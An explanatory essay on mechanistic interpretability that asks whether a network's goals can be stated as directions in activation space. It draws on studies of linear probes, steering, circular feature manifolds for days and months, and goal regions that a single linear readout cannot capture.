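# Stating a neural network's goals when the relevant features are nonlinear or multidimensional

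## Features, directions and goals stated in terms of them

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, transforms the list using weights fixed by training, and passes on the result. The list a layer holds for a given input is an activation, and the vector space of all the lists it could hold is its activation space. No programmer decides what these numbers represent, so mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, tries to recover their meaning after training. One hope is to learn what goals a network has, if any. Researchers often describe such goals geometrically. They name a direction in activation space, identify it with a concept such as honesty or the user's approval, and describe the network as acting to increase the activation along that direction. Whether such a description is right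 depends on how the network encodes and evaluates the things it represents.

### Activations, features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) treats a feature as a function from inputs to one or more numbers. For example, a feature might map each written integer to its value. A direction is a vector of length 1 in activation space. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, a single number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

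Suppose a toy layer holds only two numbers. The direction w = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is about food", and the direction v = (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to w, stands for "this text is in French". If some text produces the activation h = (2, 1), then w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and v·h = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. These are the weights on food and French, so h = 2w + 1v. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general form, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a weight, and a dot product approximately recovers each weight. The recovery is only approximate because a real network can represent more features than its layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and then the directions cannot all be at right angles. The scheme still works if few features are active at once.

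A linear probe is a formula w·h + b that a researcher fits to labelled examples so that its output predicts some property. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations by reconstructing each activation as a weighted sum of as few directions as possible. If the first two of its five directions were w and v, it would ideally code h as (2, 1, 0, 0, 0). Both are examples of a readout, a function that a researcher's tool or the network's own later computation uses to extract a value from an activation.

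Steering changes activations during a run to see how behaviour changes. Usually the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction and, *From Weights to Activations* (2026) stresses, leaves the weights unchanged. Adding 3w to h gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a reading of 5 for food and still 1 for French. If the output then turns to food, the direction affects the output. In the best-known case, researchers turned up a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text shifted towards the bridge.

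A successful probe doesn't by itself show that a network has a feature for what the probe predicts, or that the network uses that information. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes a toy network whose features are pairs of a colour and a shape. A linear probe could predict "red" from its activations, even though the network has no feature for red. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for conflating the claim that a network forms a representation from which a linear readout can recover a feature with the claim that later computation uses that representation. Probes can provide evidence for the first claim, but testing the second requires an intervention such as steering.

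### What counts as a goal

Here, a goal means an internal evaluation of outcomes that steers action towards the outcomes it ranks higher. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) draws a similar account from cognitive science and computer science, in which goals are representations that control behaviour rationally and combine with knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Habits don't adjust in this way, so psychologists test for goals by moving the water in a rat's maze. If the rat then stops going to the old spot, they take its behaviour to be directed at a goal.

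Abel and Ho also point out that a number in such an evaluation, like a reward of 7, has meaning only through the ordering of preferences it helps to express. Under the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two utility functions express the same preferences if they differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. So neither the length of w nor the constant b in a probe changes which goal is expressed.

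Representing something is different from having it as a goal. A doctor tracks a patient's fever but wants it gone, and a chess commentator can follow White's advantage without caring who wins. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with ice cream, which a system may represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation).

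In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a probe to find a record of where a model's goal was, but this did not identify what makes the model go there. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate a grid written out as text towards a goal square, and they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a small nonlinear probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe recovered between 83% and 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, though it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. So the model does represent roughly where the goal square is, apparently in a nonlinear form. The experimenters then replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent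 stood elsewhere. Editing a single layer at the kind of position they had probed did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they edited all layers at once, either at the tokens (words or pieces of words) that spelled out the grid or at the token just before the move. They call these edits preliminary.

Showing that a network has a goal requires evidence that it ranks outcomes and that its actions follow that ranking when circumstances change. Even evidence that it causally uses a feature would not be enough, because a translation model can use a French feature to produce French without comparing any outcomes.

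*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, that probing for them assumes networks store them in a form a probe can detect, and that goal-directed behaviour may instead emerge from interaction with an environment. If that is right, some systems pursue goals that don't correspond to any direction or more complex shape in activation space. Anyone who states a goal in terms of directions still assumes that the goal is internal to the network.

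### The linear goal statement

Let h be the activation with which a network represents an outcome, and let w be a direction. The linear goal statement is that the network acts to raise w·h, meaning that of two outcomes it could bring about, it acts to bring about the one whose representation has the larger projection onto w. This does not imply that the network tampers with its own activations. A goal of lowering a feature is the same statement with −w in place of w. Statements about several directions also reduce to a statement about one, since a weighted sum of projections is, up to scale, a projection onto a single direction. In the toy layer, a network that favours food and disfavours French with equal weight would score h as w·h − v·h = 2 − 1 = 1, which equals (w − v)·h.

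Gilg and colleagues came close to testing a statement of this kind. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks to choose between, fitted a utility to each task from the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the activation at the end of the task's text. On tasks held out from training, the predictions correlated with measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. In Gemma, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.5 points below matched benign ones under the default assistant persona, but 1.2 points above them when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. Steering one task's tokens along the probe's direction w and the other's against it changed the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% at one end of the steering range to about 99% at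 the other. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

That is good evidence for a linear evaluation of tasks. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the models were choosing which of two requests to carry out immediately and did not have to pursue an outcome over many steps. A correlation of 0.87 also leaves about a quarter of the variation in Gemma's utilities unexplained, which could be noise or structure that no linear probe can pick up.

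The linear goal statement rests on three assumptions. One is that a single number, the projection onto w, captures everything about an outcome that matters to the goal. In the toy layer, the activations (2, 1) and (−1.2, 3.4) both project to 2, so the outcomes behind them count as equally good under this statement, even though their values for French are 1 and −3.

Stating a goal as a weighted sum of features assumes that the readout is linear, so features trade off against each other at a fixed rate. Abel and Ho use the example of running the Boston marathon without getting injured. A weighted sum of "fast time" and "no injury" can express a preference for both, but it implies that a fast enough time would make up for a broken ankle, which many runners would dispute.

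Finally, a linear goal statement implies that more is always better. One about room temperature, for example, describes something that heats the room forever. But many ordinary goals have a level that is enough, or a level that is too much. Abel and Ho mention recent work in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) on goals of keeping an accumulated quantity within a range.

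The last assumption follows from the one before, since a linear score never rises and then falls, but it needs stating separately because a readout can be curved and still never fall. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that behaviour responds to steering strength along an S-shaped curve, which is roughly linear for small pushes and then flattens. Gilg and colleagues saw something similar when they steered only one of two benign tasks. Pushing its score down could decide the choice, but pushing it up helped only a little, which they attributed to the models already valuing most such tasks highly. A curve that keeps rising, however slowly, ranks definite outcomes as a straight line does and differs only when the network has to weigh risks, whereas a curve that rises and then falls changes the ranking of definite outcomes too.

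### Two meanings of "linear"

Much of the appeal of directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features linearly in their activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the paper that made the phrase popular, calls a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count five papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 447 new ones in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis says that every feature has a single direction, while the weak form covers only some features. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

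They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and one of their examples shows why. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held the current player's stone or the opponent's reached 99%. The encoding had looked nonlinear until the researchers probed for a different feature. Networks also depart from the hypothesis in other ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change from layer to layer and are rarely exactly at right angles, though steering often works even when the hypothesis holds only partly.

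The linear representation hypothesis concerns the step from features to activations, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says explicitly that only this step is linear. A goal concerns a later step, in which the network evaluates what it has represented. Even if every feature had its own direction, the evaluation could combine those features in any way that later layers can compute.

The hypothesis is ambiguous, and Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, tried to clarify it in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He wrote that the earlier definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim has two parts. Composition as addition means that the network represents several features together by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that multiplying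 a feature's vector by a positive number represents the same feature more or less strongly. Olah considered mathematical linearity the deeper property. He thought most existing methods would still work if some features turned out to be multidimensional, but that without addition and scaling it would be "back to the drawing board".

A circle shows how a feature can have the second property without the first. Suppose a network represents the days of the week at equal angles around a circle in a plane, with coordinates along two perpendicular directions p and q. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). Adding a vector for French at right angles to the plane leaves both coordinates unchanged, so composition works. Doubling Tuesday's vector gives about (1.25, 1.56), which is at the same angle and so still represents Tuesday, but more strongly. Each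 day corresponds to a ray from zero, and the ray's angle determines which day it is.

But no single projection gives the day. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along p. Tilting the direction can separate them, but projecting the circle onto any one direction still interleaves days from opposite sides of the week. To identify only Tuesdays, the direction through Tuesday is enough. Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They describe them much as Olah does, as linear because each circle lies within a small linear subspace and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. They count a feature as truly multidimensional only if it cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

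Olah was not confident that his definitions would last, and he considered requiring that a linear function could recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise. Scaling also needs care. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish presence-coding features, which detect whether something is there, from value-coding features, which carry a quantity that a linear readout can recover. In one experiment, they trained a small network to judge the relative positions of American cities. Linear probes explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities they had not been fitted on. Removing the coordinate directions from the network's embeddings reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%.

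A linear readout works very well there, but doubling a city's coordinates represents a different place, not the same city more intensely. Whether this violates Olah's condition depends on how we define the feature. If the feature is "how far east", more activation means more of it, but if it is "being in Denver", the size of the activation helps identify the place.

### Where goals depart from the statement

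A gardener wants to plant in spring. If a network represents the time of year on a circle, as some language models seem to do for months, the circle is a feature manifold, the curve or surface that the values of one feature trace out in activation space. The gardener's goal corresponds to a stretch of the circle, say from late March to early May. Such a set of satisfactory values is a goal region. Representing April more strongly doesn't meet the goal any better, and moving further round the circle leads to July. The encoding can still be linear in Olah's mathematical sense, but one number is not enough to describe the time of year, so we can't assume that more is better.

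Suppose a staircase has a light switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the light is on only when the switches are in different positions. Someone who wants the light on wants the switches to be in different positions, and no weighted sum of the two positions can express that goal. If up is 1 and down is 0, both weights must be positive for one switch up to score higher than none, but both must be negative for one switch up to score higher than two. Each switch could have its own direction in activation space, as the strong linear representation hypothesis requires, and the goal would still need a nonlinear readout of the two.

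With a car horn, by contrast, the amount of one signal determines what it conveys. A light tap greets a neighbour, and a long blast warns or rebukes. A network that uses a direction this way has a magnitude code. For instance, a projection of 2 might stand for a greeting and a projection of 6 for a warning. If such a network aims to greet people, describing it as "acting to raise w·h" would wrongly predict that it ends up warning them. A magnitude code also breaks Olah's condition on scaling, because tripling the vector changes what it represents. Lee and colleagues' counterexamples to the strong hypothesis include a possibly related case, a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in a sequence by concentric shells, though position is not an evaluation of outcomes.

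## Features that need more than one dimension

The circle of weekdays lies in a plane, which two perpendicular directions can describe. A defender of the strong linear representation hypothesis could therefore reply that the network has two ordinary features, one for each coordinate, and that weekdays happen to use both. To assess this reply, we need a test for whether two coordinates belong to a single feature. Engels and colleagues proposed such a test and searched trained language models for features that pass it.

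### When a feature cannot be split

Plotting a feature's value for every input on which it is active gives a cloud of points. Engels and colleagues call the feature reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that the coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that are either independent or a mixture. They are independent if knowing a gives no information about b, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). They are a mixture if the cloud consists of two populations that don't overlap and b is zero throughout one of them. If no rotation and shift produces either result, the feature is irreducible.

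Latitude and longitude are the standard example of independence. Roughly speaking, knowing how far north a place is doesn't help us guess how far east it is, so these are two features that often occur together. Dog breeds are the standard example of a mixture. Suppose a network gives each breed its own axis, with poodles at (1, 0, 0), beagles at (0, 1, 0) and pugs at (0, 0, 1). Every dog that isn't a poodle is at exactly 0 on the poodle axis, so we can treat that axis as a separate feature.

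Days of the week are mutually exclusive, just as breeds are, and a network could also have represented each day on its own axis. So whether a feature is irreducible depends on both its values and how the network arranges them. When the seven days lie on a circle, no axis has most of the days at zero, and no rotation makes the two coordinates independent.

Real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how nearly a feature meets them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about the other, so an index of 0 means that the feature splits perfectly into independent parts. For example, if seven equally common days lie exactly on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), the vertical coordinate identifies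 the day, while the horizontal one takes only four values because every day except Monday shares its value with another day. The two coordinates share about 1.95 bits, and no other rotation gives less. To estimate the index from real activations, the researchers rotated each cloud of points through 1,000 angles and sorted the points into a 40 × 40 grid at each angle.

The mixture index measures how much of the cloud fits into a thin band:

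M = the maximum, over all v and c, of P( |v·f + c| < ε × RMS(v·f + c) ).

Here f is the feature's value, v and c set the band's position, RMS is the root mean square (a typical size for the quantity in brackets), and ε, usually 0.1, sets the band's thickness. For the ideal weekday circle, the best band covers two days out of seven, or 29% of the points. For the dogs, a band around zero on the poodle axis covers every dog that isn't a poodle, which is 90% of the points if one dog in ten is a poodle. A good candidate for an irreducible feature therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

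A goal can be hard to state linearly even when the features it involves are reducible. Being near Denver, for example, requires both the right latitude and the right longitude, whether the two count as one feature or two.

### Searching for irreducible features

The search begins with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions. If the dictionary had only two directions for the weekday circle, the autoencoder would need both for almost every day, which training discourages. With more directions available, it does better by spreading them around the circle and using a few nearby ones for each day. In an experiment by Engels and colleagues with an artificial circle, an autoencoder with two directions used both for every point, while one with ten spaced them around the circle and used only some at a time.

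Neighbouring directions on a circle have a high cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product. So the researchers grouped the dictionary into clusters by this measure, hoping that each irreducible feature would get its own cluster. For each cluster, they passed ordinary text through the autoencoder and rebuilt the activations using only the directions in that cluster, skipping inputs that used none of them. They examined the resulting clouds of points using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most. They inspected some clouds by eye and computed both indices on two-dimensional slices.

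In GPT-2, about 25,000 directions from layer 7 were sorted into 1,000 clusters. Of the roughly 500 clusters inspected, three contained clear circles, for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, the 65,536 directions at layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters, and the roughly 2,000 inspected again included circles for days and months. Mistral's circles also included related words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first tracked how strongly the feature was active. The whole shape is therefore more like a cone, as Olah's scaling condition would suggest.

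The indices did reasonably well at picking out the circles the researchers already knew about. When the researchers ranked GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining the indices put days 8th and years 12th but dropped months to 105th. Most of the other high-ranking clusters have no known interpretation, so a high score is a reason to examine a cluster more closely but doesn't establish that it contains a meaningful feature.

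### Whether models use the circles

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday problems (seven days and seven durations) and 144 month problems (twelve months and twelve durations). Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about the same as guessing, even though it also has circles for days and months. Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so their ability seems tied to the calendar.

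In the published answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one month too early. This could happen if the model computes a position on a circle and stops slightly short, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Llama's weekday mistakes look different, since 18 out of 20 were Tuesday or Thursday, whatever the right answer.

Stronger evidence comes from interventions. The researchers fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activations to a unit circle, with each starting day assigned its own point. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average over all the prompts. This left the position on the circle as the only information about the starting day in that activation. In early layers of both Mistral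 and Llama, the edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with its activation from a prompt whose starting day was Thursday. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

They also tried the edit on the circle that the clustering method had found in Mistral without relying on calendar problems. They measured success as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so more negative is better. At layer 8, the result was −2.01 for this circle and −2.58 for the circle fitted to the problems. But when they used the same two circles at layer 6, the one from clustering achieved −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect, at 0.03. The clustering method may therefore have found something closer to what the model uses.

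In another experiment, the researchers moved the activation to points that no real prompt produces. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles around the circle and distances from its centre of 0 to twice the normal radius, and recorded the model's preferred answer at each point. They concluded from the pattern of answers that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

The answers to the problems also formed a circle in Mistral's later layers, although the leading principal components showed no obvious pattern for them. The circle became clear when the researchers used regression to subtract everything they could predict from the starting day and the duration separately.

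All this is good evidence that these models compute with a two-dimensional representation, though not that they prefer any day to another.

### Where curved features come from

Circles may arise from the way people write. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. Word embeddings are simple models that learn one vector for each word from such counts. The paper proves that if the pattern holds exactly, the months' coordinates in these models are waves around the year, given by multiples of cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on, where θ is the month's angle. Under the pattern found in real text, the faster waves have smaller multipliers. The two slowest waves trace a circle, and the faster ones add ripples to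 it.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The month circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, provided the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They suggest this is because many other words also vary with the season, so the rest of the vocabulary still carries information about the time of year. A network can therefore learn a circle from the statistics of text without using it, which would explain GPT-2's failure at calendar problems.

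Distances on such shapes can also be meaningful. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the cosine similarity of two activations may encode the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold. If so, the straight-line distance between two points on a circle, measured across its inside, can be a poor guide to how closely their meanings are related.

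### How a model builds and reads a curve

The most detailed account of how a network uses a curved feature concerns line breaks. In text with a fixed width, a new line starts whenever the next word would not fit. A language model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so to predict a line break it must track the number of characters already on the line, the width of the column and the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

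The model encodes the character count, a one-dimensional quantity, in a six-dimensional space. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe after the second layer did not reveal this curve, although it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count.

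The model relies on those six dimensions to predict line breaks. Removing them made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 directions. With a single direction, the model would have to crowd neighbouring counts together or make the activations for high counts enormous. On a curve in a few dimensions, all the activations can have a similar size while neighbouring counts remain distinguishable. Packing many points into few dimensions causes the ripples, in which the cosine similarity between two counts' activations falls below zero and then rises above it again as the counts get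 further apart.

Several attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another, together produce the curve. In the first layer, each of five important heads writes its output nearly along a straight ray. The rays point in different directions and the heads respond to different parts of the line, so the sum of their outputs bends. Heads in the second layer sharpen the estimate, raising the variance it explains from 93% to 97%.

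Later heads use the curve to detect the end of the line. The model represents the column width on a second curve, and these "boundary heads" rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product of the two is then large just when the line is nearly full. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between counts and widths is never more than about 0.25, and afterwards it is close to 1 for the pairs that line up. With a one-dimensional encoding, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and that product keeps growing with the count instead of peaking at the right place. A single boundary head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

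The final step is simpler. Near the end of the network, the representations of the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

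So a network can use curved features to compute a quantity that later layers read linearly. Haiku is predicting how a text continues, and nothing here suggests that it has a goal of keeping lines short. But if some network did have that goal, a direction in a late layer might express it well, even if early layers represented the position in the line as a rippled curve. The accuracy of a linear goal statement could therefore depend on the layer it refers to.

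Addition may be another computation that relies on curves. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier findings that language models arrange numbers in a helix, which lets them add by matrix multiplication. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 paper on addition as evidence that models encode periodic concepts in circles. A helix that makes a full turn every ten numbers could help because its angle would represent a number's last digit and its height the overall size. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 would share an angle and differ in height, and adding 4 would mean turning four tenths of a circle and moving up by four.

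### One feature or many directions

A circle that a model uses could be one feature or a set of ordinary directions that work together. In Engels and colleagues' sweep over angles and radii, for example, Mistral might score each of the seven days along that day's direction and choose the highest. For an activation at radius r and angle θ, the score for a day at angle φ would be r × cos(θ − φ). Changing r multiplies all seven scores by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring day depends only on the angle. A model that reads the angle directly would therefore give the same answers in this experiment as one that compares seven linear readouts.

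Olah raised the general question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He noted that each ray from zero has a fixed meaning and so behaves like a one-dimensional feature, which makes a manifold something like an infinite, continuous collection of such features. He suggested that continuity makes it natural to treat them as a single multidimensional feature. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days means something, and there is less reason to think that the seven days are the real features. He also asked whether some set of directions within the manifold might be a particularly natural way to describe it. If so, that would favour thinking in terms of directions.

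Engels and colleagues tried a version of this test. In their earlier plots, the days formed tight groups at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. So they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The activations for "very early" shifted towards the previous day, and those for "very late" shifted towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

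This supports a single continuous feature, as do the positions of "weekend" and "winter" on Mistral's circles. But the researchers only made a plot. They did not check whether the model uses the intermediate positions, for example by moving an activation halfway between two days and asking about the time. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to such a check in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved activations gradually from one value to another along several manifolds, including the one for days, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Even this result is compatible with a set of overlapping directions whose strengths change gradually.

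A deeper problem with relying on irreducibility is that its definition is statistical and depends on which values occur together in a set of texts. Latitude and longitude may be nearly independent across the whole world, but if the texts mention only towns along a curving coastline, the two coordinates depend on each other however we rotate the axes. The same feature in the same network would then be reducible for one set of texts and irreducible for another.

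Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical definition doesn't involve interventions, and they describe a causal alternative in an appendix. Given a set of prompts, a subspace of activation space counts as a representation space if, for every pair of prompts, transplanting only the part of the activation that lies in it makes the model give the donor prompt's answer. The space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces that the model could process separately, so that adding the outputs from each part gives the same answer as processing both together. They preferred the statistical definition because the causal one requires a chosen set of prompts and so can't guide an open-ended search. The causal definition is more relevant to understanding goals, though, because a goal depends on how a network uses what it represents, and two coordinates can be statistically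 dependent in the training text even if the network evaluates them separately.

### How common such features are

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters by eye in GPT-2 and Mistral and found five clear circles. They list several possible reasons for finding so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss many features, or there may not be many to find.

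Bhalla and colleagues provide evidence that the clustering misses some multidimensional features. For each of three known manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, for colours, days and temperatures, they took the three autoencoder directions that best captured it and tested whether various measures of similarity would group them correctly. Cosine similarity did not, partly because the directions an autoencoder uses for opposite parts of a manifold need not be similar. Measures based on which directions are active together, or are systematically not active together, worked better. Applied without labels, one of these measures recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unfamiliar one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

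Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as "ubiquitous" in language models, but their main evidence comes from concepts chosen because they vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour. This evidence shows that curved representations are easy to find among such concepts, but not what proportion of all features they make up.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) conducted a broader survey in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They replaced the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary with units that respond to squared projections. For example, a unit that computes (p·h)² + (q·h)² responds to how far an activation h extends into the plane of p and q, whatever its angle in that plane. It can detect a whole circle of weekdays, where an ordinary dictionary would need several directions. The researchers trained these autoencoders on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model,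 and examined how many dimensions each unit needed. At layer 18, much of the structure was one-dimensional, but a long tail of units needed more dimensions, and five were enough for most units.

These figures depend on the method. They come from an autoencoder that could combine only a few squared projections in each unit. When Dooms and colleagues removed this limit, most units used nearly all the dimensions available. Autoencoders trained with different settings agreed on only 15–50% of individual units, even when they agreed on over 90% of the subspace that the units covered together. This makes it hard to say how many features of each kind there are. The researchers also did not test whether the model uses the structures they found.

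A concept can also take up different numbers of dimensions in different models. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares several ordered quantities in Qwen3-4B and two of Google's Gemma models. For the depth of nested brackets and the position of a column in a table, a single principal component captured over 90% of the variance in the middle to late layers. The size of a number needed four or five components in all three models, and the first captured only 40–62% of the variance. The row of a table needed one component at some layers of Qwen but three or four in the Gemma models. Counting components is a cruder test than the two indices, but it shows that a network doesn't necessarily store an ordered concept along a line.

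The available evidence suggests that a single direction often approximates a feature fairly well, and that the exceptions mostly involve times, places, colours and quantities. None of these studies looked for features in a network's evaluation of outcomes, so they don't show how often a goal depends on one of the exceptions. But people often have goals about these things, such as arriving by Friday or keeping a room at 20 degrees, and a network with similar goals might well represent those times or temperatures on a curve.

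## Goals as regions on a feature manifold

Suppose a network schedules deliveries for a shop and aims to have them arrive on certain days of the week. It represents the delivery day on a circle, at the angle θ = 2πk/7, where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Each day is then a point (cos θ, sin θ), and the network's goal corresponds to some of these seven points. Whether a direction can express that goal depends on which points they are and on what else the layer represents.

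### Reaching, staying in and avoiding a region

A goal region is a set of points on a feature manifold that count as success. In the simplest case, the network rates all points inside the region as equally good and all points outside it as equally bad. The network can also rank points inside the region. For example, it might accept Monday or Thursday but prefer Thursday.

The region alone doesn't determine how the goal applies over time. The network might aim for at least one delivery this month to fall in the region (reaching it), for every delivery to fall there (staying in it) or for none to (avoiding it). Avoiding a region is the same as staying in the rest of the manifold, but reaching and staying lead to different behaviour. Once a delivery has arrived on a Monday, a network that only aims to reach the region has no reason to prefer one day over another for the next delivery. Abel and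 Ho note that classical planning, an early approach to AI, states goals as conditions that a situation either meets or doesn't, and that later work adds operators from temporal logic. For the same region, the operator "eventually" can express the goal of reaching it, and "always" the goal of staying in it.

Abel and Ho also discuss goals that sort whole policies, or rules for acting, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They cite a proof that a reward depending only on the current state cannot express some of these goals. Suppose the shop has two deliveries to schedule and wants both on Monday or both on Thursday. The first delivery earns a reward of a on Monday or b on Thursday, and the second earns c or d. The acceptable plans then earn a + c and b + d, and the mixed plans earn a + d and b + c. Each pair of plans totals a + b + c + d, so the acceptable plans cannot both earn more than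 the mixed ones. For a single delivery, a reward of 1 on Monday and Thursday and 0 on the other days is enough to express "Monday or Thursday", but the network still needs a readout that distinguishes those two days from the other five.

### What one direction can express

Let w be a direction in the plane of the circle, at angle θ₀. The projection of a day at angle θ onto w is cos(θ − θ₀), which is highest at θ₀ and falls equally on both sides. The days above any given threshold are therefore those within some angle of θ₀, so a linear readout with a threshold always picks out one unbroken run of days.

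That is enough for "Saturday or Sunday". Along the direction midway between them, both days score cos(π/7), or about 0.90. Friday and Monday score cos(3π/7), about 0.22, and the other three days score below zero. Any threshold between 0.22 and 0.90 separates the weekend from the rest of the week.

Without the threshold, the linear goal statement implies that the network will choose Friday or Monday over Wednesday if no weekend slot is available. If the goal is a region with no ranking outside it, the network will be indifferent among those three days. A fixed threshold assumes that activations have similar lengths. If the network represents a particular Monday three times as strongly as usual, that Monday scores 0.67 and passes a threshold of 0.5.

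No direction and threshold can pick out exactly "Monday or Thursday". The line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Saturday inside the circle. Because the readout is linear, the score at the crossing point lies between the scores at the two ends of each line. If Monday and Thursday both scored above the threshold, the crossing point would too, and so would at least one of Tuesday and Saturday, which the goal excludes.

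A researcher might still look for a direction by averaging the activations for the days the network accepts. Monday and Thursday are almost opposite each other, so they mostly cancel out. Their mean has a length of cos(3π/7), about 0.22, and points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Along that direction, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.90, while Monday and Thursday score 0.22. A goal statement based on this direction would rank two days the network rejects above both days it accepts.

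Researchers often subtract the mean of the negative examples as well, but here that doesn't change the direction. The seven points add up to zero, so the mean of the five rejected days points in the opposite direction, and subtracting it only makes the vector longer. A linear probe fitted by least squares finds the same direction, though its poor fit would be a warning. It explains about 4% of the variance in whether a day is acceptable, whereas a probe for "Saturday or Sunday" explains 65%.

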